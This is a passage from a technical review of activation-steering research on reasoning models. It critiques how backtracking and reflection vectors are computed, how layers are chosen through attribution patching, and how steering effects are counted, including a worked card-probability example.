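$$\hat u_\ell^{\,c} = \frac{\lVert m_\ell \rVert}{\lVert u_\ell^{\,c} \rVert}\, u_\ell^{\,c}$$

After rescaling, every behaviour's vector at a given layer has the same length, so a steering strength of 1 changes the activations by the same amount for each behaviour. Rescaling also makes strengths easier to compare between layers, where activations can differ greatly in size.

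But rescaling discards the size of the original difference. If a category has few examples, or if its activations hardly differ from the average, $u_\ell^{\,c}$ may be short and mostly noise, and rescaling still stretches it to full length. A full-length vector is therefore no evidence that the model represents the behaviour clearly.

### A worked example

Suppose again that activations have only two dimensions and average (3, 1) on backtracking tokens and (1, 1) on all others, and that backtracking fills 10% of the tokens. The overall mean is

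$$0.1 \times (3, 1) + 0.9 \times (1, 1) = (1.2,\, 1)$$

Subtracting the average of all tokens from the backtracking average gives (1.8, 0), while subtracting the average of only the other tokens gives (2, 0). Both vectors point in the same direction, but the first is 10% shorter because backtracking makes up 10% of the text.

The mean activation (1.2, 1) has length $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.56$, so rescaling turns both vectors into (1.56, 0). Including the backtracking tokens in the comparison set therefore doesn't change the final vector. Rescaling would make a difference vector of length 0.2 almost eight times longer.

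This exact match requires every token to carry equal weight. In the study's formula, every trace carries equal weight instead, and the two averages cover different sets of traces. The vector then has two parts (leaving out the layer $\ell$):

$$u^{c} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{p \in D_c}\big(\bar a^{\,c}(p) - \bar a(p)\big) \; + \; \Big(\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{p \in D_c}\bar a(p) - m\Big)$$

The sum on the left compares backtracking with the rest of the same trace, while the bracket on the right compares traces that contain backtracking with traces in general, regardless of where the backtracking occurs.

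Two traces of equal weight illustrate the effect. In one, a geometry problem, backtracking makes up 10% of the text and averages (3, 2), while the other tokens average (1, 2). The other trace is a riddle with no backtracking, and its tokens average (1, 0). The overall mean is (1.1, 1), so the formula gives (1.9, 1). Within the geometry trace, backtracking differs from other text only along the first axis, but the vector points 28 degrees away from that axis because it also picks up the difference between the geometry problem and the riddle.

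Using tasks from ten categories should reduce this problem, but doesn't remove it if the model backtracks more in some categories than in others. Troitskii and colleagues report that only 193 of the 500 Llama-8B traces that Venhoff and colleagues released contain the word "wait". The backtracking average may therefore come from a minority of the traces, and probably not a random one. Ward and colleagues use the same formula, so their vectors may have the same problem.

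The comparison set causes another, less obvious difference. Every window starts at the beginning of a segment, while the overall mean covers all tokens, most of which are in the middle of a sentence. If $\mu_c$ is the average for category $c$, $\mu_{\text{start}}$ the average over the windows of all categories, and $\mu$ the overall mean, then

$$\mu_c - \mu = (\mu_c - \mu_{\text{start}}) + (\mu_{\text{start}} - \mu)$$

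The second bracket is the same for every behaviour, so it makes the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing more alike than the behaviours themselves are. Subtracting $\mu_{\text{start}}$ instead of $\mu$ would remove that bracket.

### Taking activations from an earlier sentence

Ward and colleagues tested whether the signal for backtracking appears even earlier than the preceding token. They computed vectors at layer 10 of the R1-distilled Llama-8B from windows of tokens at different distances from the start of backtracking, then steered the model with each vector at several strengths. Vectors from windows 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking worked best, and they worked better than a vector taken from the backtracking itself. Those tokens usually fall at the beginning of the previous sentence.

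This result makes it less likely that the vector simply encodes that the current word is "Wait". A vector taken from "Wait" tokens could partly encode this, but at the offset positions the model has not written the word yet. The activations there could still contain a plan to write it, or something that often comes before backtracking, such as a difficult step.

The experiment measured how well a vector works when added during generation. A vector can work well without coming from where the decision to backtrack happens, so the result doesn't show that the model decides 13 to 8 tokens in advance. The offset is also the best result from a search over one model and one layer. Ward and colleagues scored the search by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which exaggerates the effect of strong steering compared with GPT-4o's labels.

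### Using one token per step

Other researchers record a single token for each step of the reasoning. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, split traces at blank lines and treat a step as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". If $R$ is the set of reflection steps, $N$ the set of other steps and $z_\ell(s)$ the activation at the first token of step $s$, the direction is

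$$d_\ell = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{s \in R} z_\ell(s) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{s \in N} z_\ell(s)$$

Yan and colleagues compute two directions per layer, one from the output of the attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from the output of the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They don't use the residual stream itself. They leave out the last step of each trace because it usually just states the conclusion.

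Comparing first tokens only with other first tokens removes the component they share from starting a segment. Yan and colleagues chose this position because they think the model decides there whether to reflect or carry on. But if a step starts with "Wait", the model has already made that choice by the time it processes the token. Their reason better supports recording at the blank line just before the step. Steering with their direction raised and lowered the number of reflection steps as expected, so the first token is a usable place to measure, though it may not be the best one.

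*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for shortening reasoning traces, does use the blank line. It sorts paragraphs into three types using keywords. A paragraph that starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase like "another approach" is a transition, which roughly corresponds to backtracking. One that starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase like "make sure" is a reflection, where the model checks its work. All other paragraphs count as execution, where the model solves the problem step by step.

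They record the activation at a paragraph break, but it is unclear whether they mean the break before or after the paragraph. They call it the first token, which suggests the break before, but they also say it captures all the information in the paragraph, which is possible only for the break after. The difference matters because the activation before a "Wait" paragraph can contain only the tendency to reflect, while the activation after it can contain information about the reflection itself.

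The vector is the execution average minus the combined average for reflection and transition:

$$S = \bar H_{\text{execution}} - \bar H_{\text{reflection or transition}}$$

Its sign is the reverse of the other vectors described so far, so adding $S$ makes reflection and changes of approach less common.

SEAL's contrast is cleaner in one way, because its comparison set contains no paragraphs labelled as reflection or transition. But it is less specific, because it averages reflection (such as checking a sum) together with transition (such as abandoning a method), so the vector cannot separate them. Chen and colleagues justify merging the two with a two-dimensional plot of activations, in which reflection and transition lie closer to each other than to execution.

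The exact keywords seemed to matter little. Without steering, the R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B scored 67.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Steering raised its score to 78.0% with a vector built using only the opening words, 75.6% using only the phrases, and 78.0% using both rules. Chen and colleagues concluded that rough rules are enough if they capture the general idea of reflection and transition.

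### Comparing answers the model keeps with answers it rechecks

A "Wait" paragraph and an execution paragraph differ in many ways besides the behaviour. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) uses only answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. Models often propose the same answer several times, with more checking in between.

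They recorded activations at the last token of each proposal in three 32-billion-parameter models, including the R1-distilled Qwen-32B, then subtracted the average for earlier proposals from the average for final ones. The next word was one like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" at least half the time after an earlier proposal, and at most about 2% of the time after a final one. The two sets contain similar sentences but differ strongly in what comes next. They also differ in position, since final proposals come later in the trace.

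Cheng and colleagues compared this direction with one computed at a different point in the text. After each proposal, they added a sentence in which the model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They split the cases into high and low confidence and took the difference between the groups' mean activations at the end of the added sentence. On the R1-distilled Qwen-32B, switching between positive and negative steering changed the probability of a backtracking word by 81 percentage points with the first direction and 74 points with the confidence direction. In the other two models, the confidence direction did slightly better.

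A direction can therefore control backtracking even if researchers computed it from tokens where the model was neither backtracking nor about to backtrack. This weakens any argument that uses successful steering to show that researchers chose the right tokens, including Ward and colleagues' argument for their offset.

### Positions that do not reliably produce the behaviour

All these methods treat each detected case as a full example of the behaviour. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) questioned this in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* by measuring how often the behaviour recurs when the model generates again from the same point.

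They ran the R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B on 100 mathematics problems and used keyword rules like SEAL's to find 541 paragraphs with signs of reflection or transition. For each paragraph, they kept the trace up to that point and had the model continue it ten times, with random sampling and at most 128 new tokens. The stability score is the fraction of continuations in which the behaviour appeared again.

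At 292 of the 541 positions (54%), it never did. Only 36 positions (6.7%) scored 0.8 or higher, the threshold that Zhuang and colleagues later chose. The mean score was 0.167.

Ten continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 10%, the behaviour will be missing from all ten about 35% of the time, and if it is 20%, about 11% of the time. So a score of zero doesn't mean that the behaviour was a fluke, though it does make a high probability very unlikely. The low mean score is hard to explain by chance.

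### The dilution argument

Zhuang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why unstable positions could spoil a vector. At a detected position $b$, they write the activation as

$$h_b = z_b\,\delta + \mu(c_b) + \varepsilon_b$$

Here $\delta$ is the true direction of the behaviour, $\mu(c_b)$ depends on the context $c_b$ (the problem and the reasoning so far), and $\varepsilon_b$ is noise. The variable $z_b$ is 1 if the model is committed to the behaviour, which happens with probability $p_b$, and 0 otherwise. Execution paragraphs have only the context and noise terms.

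They assume that the contexts cancel on average within each problem, that the noise is independent and averages to zero, and that execution paragraphs contain none of the behaviour. The expected difference of means for a problem is then

$$\mathbb{E}[d] \approx \bar p\,\delta$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_b$ over the detected positions. With $\bar p = 0.167$, only about a sixth of the full signal remains. Rescaling can restore the vector's length but not its direction, because it stretches the noise along with the signal.

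To fix this, they keep only positions with a stability score of at least 0.8. The 36 remaining positions have an average score of about 0.9, so the expected signal is about 5.4 times as strong (0.9/0.167).

However, averaging fewer positions leaves more noise. In this model, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to $\bar p\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of positions. That gives $0.167 \times \sqrt{541} \approx 3.9$ for the full set and $0.9 \times \sqrt{36} = 5.4$ for the filtered one. By this estimate, filtering improves the ratio by a factor of only about 1.4.

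### What the filter achieved

To test the filter, Zhuang and colleagues steered the model away from reflection and measured its accuracy on MATH-500. They limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which by itself favors shorter reasoning. They also built five control vectors, each from as many positions as the filtered vector, chosen at random. In another variant, called soft weighting, they kept every position in the average but weighted each in proportion to its score.

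| Vector | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.182 |
| all 541 positions | 0.426 |
| random positions, same number as filtered (mean of five) | 0.425 |
| soft weighting | 0.448 |
| stability score of at least 0.8 | 0.496 |

The random vectors' scores had a standard deviation of 0.023, so the filtered vector scored about three standard deviations above their mean. Using fewer positions therefore doesn't explain the gain, but using more stable ones might. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because Zhuang and colleagues chose the 0.8 threshold by comparing accuracies on the same 500 problems.

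The control also casts doubt on the explanation that the average over all 541 positions was too noisy. In the dilution model, using a random 36 positions instead should reduce the signal-to-noise ratio from 3.9 to about 1.0, but accuracy was almost exactly the same.

The soft-weighting result also suggests that stable and unstable positions differ systematically, so that filtering changes what the vector represents as well as reducing noise. If independent noise were the only problem, weighting each position by its probability would work better than any cut-off. But weighting gained 2.2 percentage points over the unfiltered vector, while the cut-off gained 7.0. Errors in the ten-sample scores may account for part of this gap, but a systematic difference seems more likely.

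One possible difference is the purpose of the "wait". *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of the word before a jump in the answer's probability from those after it. Before the jump, the model tends to reconsider or extend its reasoning, while after it, the model has usually reached the solution and is double-checking. Cheng and colleagues' results show that models recheck proposed answers very regularly. If the 36 stable positions are mostly rechecks, the filtered vector would be better at stopping unnecessary rechecks but less informative about changes of approach. Reading the 36 paragraphs could settle whether they are.

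Zhuang and colleagues also found evidence against their assumption that contexts cancel. Reflection tends to occur at harder points than execution, so the difference of means can pick up the subject or difficulty of a problem. To remove some of this, they fed the model just the questions, found the four directions along which the resulting activations varied most, and deleted those components from the vector. If the columns of $V$ are these four directions, then

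$$d^{\perp} = d - V V^{\top} d$$

This raised accuracy from 0.426 to 0.442 without the filter, and from 0.496 to 0.504 with it. The gains are small, but the method might also help with the difference between traces in Venhoff and colleagues' formula.

### What instability means for the steering study

The stability test used keyword labels on whole paragraphs from one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o to label shorter segments without a fixed list of words, so the 93.3% figure can't be carried over to their work.

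A behaviour that rarely recurs may also have been real when it occurred. If a model has a 10% chance of changing its approach at a given point and does so in one run, that change is real even if the other nine continuations don't repeat it. The dilution argument wrongly uses $p_b$ as the chance that the behaviour was present, even though each of the 541 positions did lead to a paragraph with a keyword. Some of those keywords were surely misleading, but a low stability score could reflect either a misleading keyword or a real but unlikely change of approach.

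Zhuang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish detected positions from execution positions by their activations. Its average confidence was 0.942 for the most stable group and 0.721 for the least stable, where 0.5 would be a guess. Stability and confidence were only weakly correlated (0.165). Even the unstable positions therefore looked different from execution positions, although the classifier may have relied partly on opening words such as "Wait".

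How much instability matters depends on which token's activation the researchers record. At the token before a segment, the activation is the same in the original run and all ten continuations because the preceding text is identical. That activation can only reflect how likely the behaviour is, so positions with a low probability should contribute little. Inside the segment, the activations come from a run in which the model did backtrack. Most of the tokens in Venhoff and colleagues' window lie inside the segment, so their vectors should be diluted less by low-probability positions than vectors taken only from the preceding token.

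## Choosing the layer

The difference of means gives one candidate vector per layer, so each behaviour has 28 candidates in Qwen-1.5B, 32 in Llama-8B and 48 in Qwen-14B. Testing all 432 vectors for four behaviours on 50 tasks, once by adding the vector and once by subtracting it, would produce 43,200 traces for GPT-4o to label. Venhoff and colleagues needed much less compute because they used gradients to estimate how strongly each candidate would change the model's next-token prediction, and steered only with the candidates they selected this way.

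### Activation patching

Activation patching tests which parts of a network affect a given output. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect. They run it on the first input again, but replace one activation with the corresponding activation from the second run. If the output changes a lot, that activation affects how the model responds to the difference between the inputs. Kevin Meng and colleagues used the technique in 2022 to locate factual associations in GPT models.

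Suppose two reasoning traces are identical except that one contains an arithmetic error, which the model follows with "Wait". Researchers could take the residual stream after layer 12 at the full stop following the error and copy it into the run without the error. If "Wait" becomes more likely in that run, the copied activation contains information that leads the model to write it.

Let $L$ be a number computed from the model's output, such as the probability of "Wait". The patching effect is

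$$\Delta L = L(a_{\text{patch}}) - L(a_{\text{clean}})$$

where $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the original activation and $a_{\text{patch}}$ its replacement. Every layer and position needs its own run, which is what makes the method expensive.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order estimate. Neel Nanda, one of the steering study's five authors, described it in 2023. For a small change in the activation, the change in $L$ is roughly the change in the activation times the gradient:

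$$\Delta L \approx (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a L(a_{\text{clean}})$$

One backward pass computes this gradient for all layers. For 1,000 labelled segments in Qwen-14B, exact patching would take 48,000 patched runs, while attribution patching takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

Venhoff and colleagues had no matched traces to copy activations from, so they used the candidate vector itself as the change. At the token just before each labelled segment, the patched activation is $a + u$, and the estimated effect is simply $u \cdot \nabla_a L$. They averaged its absolute value over all segments of a category in the 500 traces. If $N_c$ is the number of segments in category $c$, and $g_{\ell,i}$ is the gradient at layer $\ell$ just before segment $i$, the score is

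$$s_\ell^{\,c} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c} \left| u_\ell^{\,c} \cdot g_{\ell,i} \right|$$

As the output measure $L$ they name the KL divergence of the next-token prediction. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If $p_v$ and $q_v$ are the two probabilities of token $v$, it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

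A high score means the vector has a large effect at that layer, but not necessarily the intended one. The KL divergence rises whether "Wait" becomes more likely, becomes less likely, or is replaced by nonsense, and the absolute value removes any remaining information about the sign. The score also measures only the effect of a single added vector on the next token, whereas steering is meant to change a whole trace. The score can therefore narrow down the candidates, but only the steering experiments can show whether a vector produces the behaviour.

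### The chosen layers

For each behaviour, Venhoff and colleagues chose the layer with the highest score, excluding some early layers. The table also gives each layer as a share of the model's depth.

| Behaviour | Llama-8B (32 layers) | Qwen-1.5B (28 layers) | Qwen-14B (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 12 (37.5%) | 17 (60.7%) | 29 (60.4%) |
| Uncertainty estimation | 12 (37.5%) | 18 (64.3%) | 29 (60.4%) |
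| Example testing | 12 (37.5%) | 15 (53.6%) | 29 (60.4%) |
| Adding knowledge | 12 (37.5%) | 18 (64.3%) | 24 (50.0%) |

The chosen layers range from 37.5% to 64.3% of the depth, so the paper's description of the scores as peaking in the middle layers of each model is only loosely true. The peak comes well before the middle in Llama-8B and at the middle or after it in the Qwen models.

The difference matters when researchers carry a layer over from one model to another. In their later work on base models, Venhoff and colleagues trained steering vectors at 37% of the depth, citing layer 12 of the distilled Llama-8B as justification. In a 48-layer Qwen model, 37% is about layer 18, which is 11 layers before the layer they chose for backtracking in Qwen-14B. Their earlier results therefore support this depth only for Llama, although the vectors trained there in Qwen may still work because they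 were optimised directly for the behaviour.

In Llama-8B, all four behaviours peak at layer 12. The model may handle all of them there. The shared peak could also arise because the vectors have a component in common, since every window starts at the beginning of a segment, or because the gradient at layer 12 is large for many directions. Scoring random vectors, or the vector for deduction, in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

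### Excluding the early layers

Llama-8B's scores are also high in its first layers. Venhoff and colleagues excluded these because the vectors there look like representations of particular words. To measure this, they compared each vector with the model's token embeddings, the initial vectors $E_i$ that the model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary, and took the highest cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u_\ell^{\,c}) = \max_i \frac{u_\ell^{\,c} \cdot E_i}{\lVert u_\ell^{\,c} \rVert\, \lVert E_i \rVert}$$

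In Llama-8B, the similarity is high in the first layers. In Qwen-14B, it is more uniform across layers, so there was less reason to exclude any. The paper doesn't show these results for Qwen-1.5B, the third steered model.

Token embeddings could explain the pattern in Llama-8B. After two or three layers, a token's embedding can still make up much of the residual stream. If many backtracking windows contain "Wait", their average activation will include part of that word's embedding, and so will the difference of means. Adding this vector at a full stop makes the activation there resemble the one for "Wait". The model may then predict what usually follows "Wait", such as a comma. This large change in the next-token prediction gives the vector a high score, even if it represents nothing beyond the word.

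The same argument should apply to Qwen-14B, which also starts from token embeddings. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' architectures but don't say which architectural feature is responsible. One possibility is that Qwen's first layers add much larger vectors, which would outweigh the embeddings sooner.

The measure has two limitations. Because it takes the maximum over about 128,000 tokens, even a random vector gets a positive value, which in Llama-8B's 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.07 if the embeddings pointed in random directions. The measure can also miss a mixture of words. A vector made of equal parts of three unrelated embeddings, say for "Wait", "Hmm" and "But", has a similarity of 0.58 to each, although it consists entirely of word representations. Venhoff and colleagues give no threshold above which they excluded a layer.

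### The gradient of the KL divergence

The scoring method has a more basic problem. In the paper, $L$ is most naturally read as the KL divergence between the model's original prediction and its prediction after patching, and the first-order estimate of that divergence is always zero.

Let $p$ be the original next-token distribution and $q(a)$ the distribution when the activation is $a$, so that $q(a_{\text{clean}}) = p$. Then

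$$\nabla_a L = \nabla_a \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v(a)} = -\sum_v \frac{p_v}{q_v(a)}\,\nabla_a q_v(a)$$

$$\text{at } a = a_{\text{clean}}: \quad \nabla_a L = -\sum_v \nabla_a q_v = -\nabla_a \sum_v q_v = -\nabla_a 1 = 0$$

The divergence can't be negative and equals zero at the original activation, so that activation is a minimum, where the slope is zero. Swapping the two distributions in the formula doesn't help, because the same argument applies.

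The effect of a small change appears only in the second-order term. Let $\delta_v$ be the change that $u$ causes in the logit of token $v$, which is the model's score for the token before it converts scores into probabilities. If $\bar\delta$ is the average change, weighted by $p$, then

$$L(a_{\text{clean}} + u) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p_v (\delta_v - \bar\delta)^2$$

Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 10%, and adding $u$ raises its logit by 1 without changing the other logits. Its probability rises to about 23%. The KL divergence from the original prediction is 0.059, and the second-order estimate is 0.045. The first-order estimate is zero, and it would still be zero if $u$ raised the logit by 5.

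The published scores are not zero and have clear peaks. Unless these come from rounding errors, the program must have calculated something other than the formula with this choice of $L$. Venhoff and colleagues don't specify what it was, and their later work cites the chosen layer without returning to the calculation. There are at least three possibilities:

- They may have differentiated the log probability of the token that actually came next. The score would then measure how strongly the vector affects that token, often the first word of the behaviour, and would ignore the rest of the distribution.
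- They may have compared the prediction with some distribution other than the original one. The gradient would then usually not vanish, but its meaning would depend on the distribution they used.
- They may have taken the gradient at the patched activation. To second order, its product with $u$ is twice the KL divergence, which would rank the layers correctly. But this needs a separate run for each layer, so it would lose most of the savings.

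Until it is clear which quantity they used, the scores can't be read as estimates of KL divergence.

The figure's caption adds to the uncertainty. In the text, Venhoff and colleagues add the vector to the activation, but the caption describes the effect of removing it. If removing means subtracting, the first-order score is the same, because $-u$ gives the same absolute value as $u$. If it means ablation, which deletes only the activation's existing component along the vector, the scores could differ considerably. The caption also calls the result an "absolute mean", whereas the text describes a mean of absolute values. For two segments with effects of $+2$ and $-2$, the absolute value of the mean is 0 and the mean of the absolute values is 2.

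### The effect of vector length

The score is a dot product, so it grows in proportion to the length of the vector. Rescaling the candidate vectors to the length of the mean activation can therefore change which layer scores highest.

For example, suppose moving one unit along the vector changes the output by 0.5 at layer 12 and 0.2 at layer 20. If the original vectors have lengths 2 and 6, their scores are 1.0 and 1.2, so layer 20 scores higher. If the vectors are rescaled to the lengths of the mean activations, 10 and 18, their scores become 5.0 and 3.6, so layer 12 scores higher.

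Venhoff and colleagues introduce the rescaling before they describe the scoring, but their scoring formula uses the symbol for the original vector. Rescaled vectors would be better for comparing layers. The residual stream tends to get longer with depth, and each layer normalises its input, so a vector of fixed length has less influence where the stream is long. Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by measuring steering strength in units of the average length of the residual stream at each place they steered.

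However, rescaling makes the first-order estimate less reliable, because the estimate is accurate only for small changes and the rescaled vector is as long as the mean activation. With a change that large, the effect on the output can level off or reverse, which the gradient at the starting point doesn't capture. Running exact patching on a sample of segments would show how much this matters.

### Testing layers directly

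Many researchers choose the layer by steering at several layers and comparing the results. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods for safety-related behaviours, tests every second layer between 25% and 80% of the depth and keeps the setting that works best on a validation set. Following Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal, it also discards any vector that changes the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Venhoff and colleagues used KL divergence in the opposite way, to find layers where the vector has a large effect when backtracking is about to start, and did not measure its effect on unrelated text when choosing their layers. The two uses are compatible, since a good backtracking vector should have a large effect just before backtracking and a small one on unrelated text.

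For Llama-8B, Ward and colleagues computed a backtracking vector at each of the 32 layers, steered the model with each one, and measured the effect with a keyword count instead of gradients. Vectors computed from the distilled model's activations and from its base model's both worked best around layer 10, or 31% of the depth. Because this is close to layer 12, it is good evidence that the gradient scores identified roughly the right region in Llama-8B, even if it's unclear what they measure, but it doesn't validate the layers chosen for the two Qwen models.

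Ward and colleagues compared layers using only the token offset that had worked best at layer 10, so another layer might do better with a different offset.

They also found that vectors from later layers point more directly towards the words "wait" and "but" in the model's output, but steer less well. So the most effective vectors in Llama-8B come from layers between the early ones, where vectors resemble input words, and the late ones, where they resemble output words.

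Researchers have steered distilled Qwen models at deeper layers. Zhuang and colleagues used layer 20 of 28 in Qwen-1.5B (71% of the depth), compared with layer 17 for backtracking in the steering study. Cheng and colleagues searched all 64 layers of the distilled Qwen-32B, testing two sites in each, one after attention and one after the feed-forward part. At each site they steered in both directions at three strengths, using 50 places where the model had just proposed an answer, and measured the change in the probability that the next word was one like "Wait" or "But".

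They ignored the first and last 15% of layers. For the remaining sites, they expressed the effect in each direction as a share of the largest effect found anywhere, and looked for the site with the highest total. The effect of the direction they had computed from final and earlier answer proposals rose in the middle layers and then stayed almost constant to the end, so they treated any site above 90% of the maximum as equally good and took the earliest.

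In Qwen-32B, the best site for changing the probability of backtracking was in layer 46 (72% of the depth), both for this direction and for the one based on the model's confidence ratings. Layers 48 and 51 were best for changing the confidence rating that the model gives when asked.

The plateau may result from measuring only the next word. Near the output, a vector can raise the probability of "Wait" just by pointing towards that word, without affecting the reasoning that follows. Ward and colleagues counted words over whole traces and found that late layers did worse. Part of the gap between 31% and 72% could therefore come from the measure rather than the models.

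The best layer also depends on the vector. Cheng and colleagues used two directions to change the same probability in Olmo 3 32B, a reasoning model trained partly with reinforcement learning. One direction worked best at layer 43 and the other at layer 23. A model may therefore have no single best layer for backtracking across vectors and measures.

The best depth also appears to vary in work on related behaviours. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) reports that layers 16 to 24 of a 32-layer model usually give the best vectors for making mathematical reasoning more deliberate. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested a 36-layer Qwen model that is not a reasoning model. Steering in any region of the network improved accuracy, but steering the upper layers helped more than steering the lower ones.

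### Steering many layers or selected heads

Yan and colleagues steered away from reflection at every layer except the first six and the last six, which leaves 20 layers in Llama-8B and 16 in Qwen-1.5B. They chose to skip six at each end because that gave the highest accuracy of the numbers they tried, all at one fixed steering strength. Ward and colleagues' criterion was instead how often the behaviour appeared.

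In a test on Llama-8B at a strength of −1, steering the attention and feed-forward outputs together reduced the average reasoning length to 830 tokens, compared with 925 for feed-forward alone and 1,161 for attention alone. So the effect does not depend on only one of them. But good results from changing 20 layers at once don't show which of those layers matter.

Yan and colleagues also projected the average output of each attention head in Qwen-1.5B onto the reflection direction. Attention heads are the units that make up each layer's attention part. Only a few heads had positive projections, and most of those were in the deeper layers. They found the largest projections in the last layer, which they think directly controls words like "wait". Their method doesn't steer the last layer, so a layer can evidently have large projections without being necessary for controlling reflection.

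Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) steered only selected heads in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*. They split traces at blank lines and used keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" to label each step as linear or non-linear. For every head, they trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the head's activation at the blank line after the step. In Qwen-1.5B, the classifiers for some heads were more than 85% accurate. These heads were more common in deeper layers, although some were in the middle of the network. At randomly chosen tokens, accuracy was close to chance.

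High accuracy shows that a head's activation contains information about the kind of step, but not that the head helps cause the step. The head may just be carrying forward information about a "Wait" that the model has already written. The gradient scores have almost the opposite weakness, because they measure influence on the output but not whether that influence is related to the behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the heads by steering them. Steering the 7% with the highest accuracy changed the number of reasoning steps, while steering the 7% with the lowest accuracy had little effect. Each group contained about 24 of Qwen-1.5B's 336 heads.

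The best number of heads to steer is less clear. Zhang and colleagues describe the full method as keeping the top 10% (about 34 heads), but in a separate comparison they got the best balance of accuracy and length with about 38% (roughly 128 heads) and adopted that as their default. They ran this comparison on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, which they also used to evaluate the method, so the results on those problems may be somewhat optimistic.

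## Steering the model and counting what changed

Choosing a layer leaves one vector per behaviour in each model. To test these vectors, Venhoff and colleagues gave the three distilled models 50 new tasks. While the model worked, they added the vector at the chosen layer or subtracted it, and GPT-4o then labelled the new traces. With four vectors, two directions and one unsteered run, the test takes 450 traces per model, or 1,350 in all. The outcome for each behaviour $c$ is its share of the sentences,

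$$s_c = \frac{n_c}{N}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of sentences with that label and $N$ is the number of all sentences.

Venhoff and colleagues used 500 tasks to compute the steering vectors and tested the vectors only on 50 new tasks, although their conclusion describes steering as effective across 500 tasks.

### Results for the four behaviours

The table shows how common each behaviour was before steering and which way its share moved. The unsteered shares are averages over five distilled models on 100 tasks. Multiplying a share by the average response length of 27.6 sentences gives a rough count of the sentences per response that show that behaviour.

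| Behaviour | Unsteered share | Sentences per response | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 4% | 1.1 | share rose | share fell |
| Uncertainty estimation | 9% | 2.5 | share rose | share fell |
| Example testing | 6% | 1.7 | share rose | share fell |
| Adding knowledge | 15% | 4.1 | not described in words | not described in words |

Venhoff and colleagues report consistent effects across the models, and their chart covers Llama-8B, Qwen-1.5B and Qwen-14B. The chart also includes adding knowledge, which they illustrate with a long example, but they name only the other three behaviours when describing the results.

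The sizes of the changes appear only as bars without printed values, and later papers that cite the study don't give figures either. The chart's axis runs to 70%, far above any of the unsteered averages, which suggests that at least one behaviour took up most of the text under positive steering. The axis is labelled as a share of sentences but the caption refers to tokens, so it is unclear which the bars measure.

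Small changes would be hard to detect with 50 tasks. At the average rate, 50 unsteered traces contain about 55 backtracking sentences. If these occurred independently, the total would typically vary by about 7 by chance. It would vary more if backtracking comes in clusters. A drop from 55 to 48 could therefore be due to chance, though a drop to 10 would be convincing.

### The card problem

The printed example for adding knowledge comes from Qwen-14B, which Venhoff and colleagues steered at layer 24. The task is to work out how likely a three-card deal from a full deck is to contain exactly two hearts. There are 13 hearts and 39 other cards, so the answer is

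$$\frac{\binom{13}{2}\binom{39}{1}}{\binom{52}{3}} = \frac{78 \times 39}{22{,}100} = \frac{3{,}042}{22{,}100} \approx 13.8\%$$

The table counts GPT-4o's labelled segments in the three outputs.

| Label | Unsteered | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initializing | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Deduction | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Adding knowledge | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Uncertainty estimation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All segments | 21 | 13 | 8 |
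| Share of adding knowledge | 24% | 62% | 25% |

With the vector added, the model lists the four suits, explains what combinations are for, and introduces the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probabilities for draws without replacement. It correctly works out that 39 cards are not hearts and starts to write the right fraction, but the text breaks off before the denominator. The unsteered output also breaks off, with the denominator calculated but not the numerator.

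With the vector subtracted, the model goes straight to the calculation and describes every step in eight short segments. But it takes the third card from "the remaining 27 non-heart cards". Following its steps gives

$$\frac{78 \times 27}{22{,}100} = \frac{2{,}106}{22{,}100} \approx 9.5\%$$

GPT-4o labelled the sentence with the 27 cards as adding knowledge. The label is fair because the sentence makes a factual claim about the deck, but the claim is wrong. A count of behaviours doesn't measure whether the added knowledge or the answer is correct.

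Subtracting the vector may have caused the mistake. The model explicitly subtracts 13 from 52 when the vector is added, but skips that step under negative steering. However, any equally large disturbance might have had a similar effect, and a model of this size sometimes makes such mistakes without steering. One problem, picked as an illustration, can't show that suppressing recalled knowledge generally makes answers worse.

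In this example, subtracting the vector cut the number of adding-knowledge segments from five to two, but their share of all segments barely changed, from 24% to 25%. Counting words instead of segments gives almost the same percentages. Measured by share, as in the study, negative steering therefore had almost no effect on adding knowledge here.

In the positively steered output, adding knowledge makes up 62% of the segments but about 74% of the words, because the recalled formulas and definitions are long. Charts of sentence shares and token shares could therefore show quite different effects for the same traces.

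### What a share can hide

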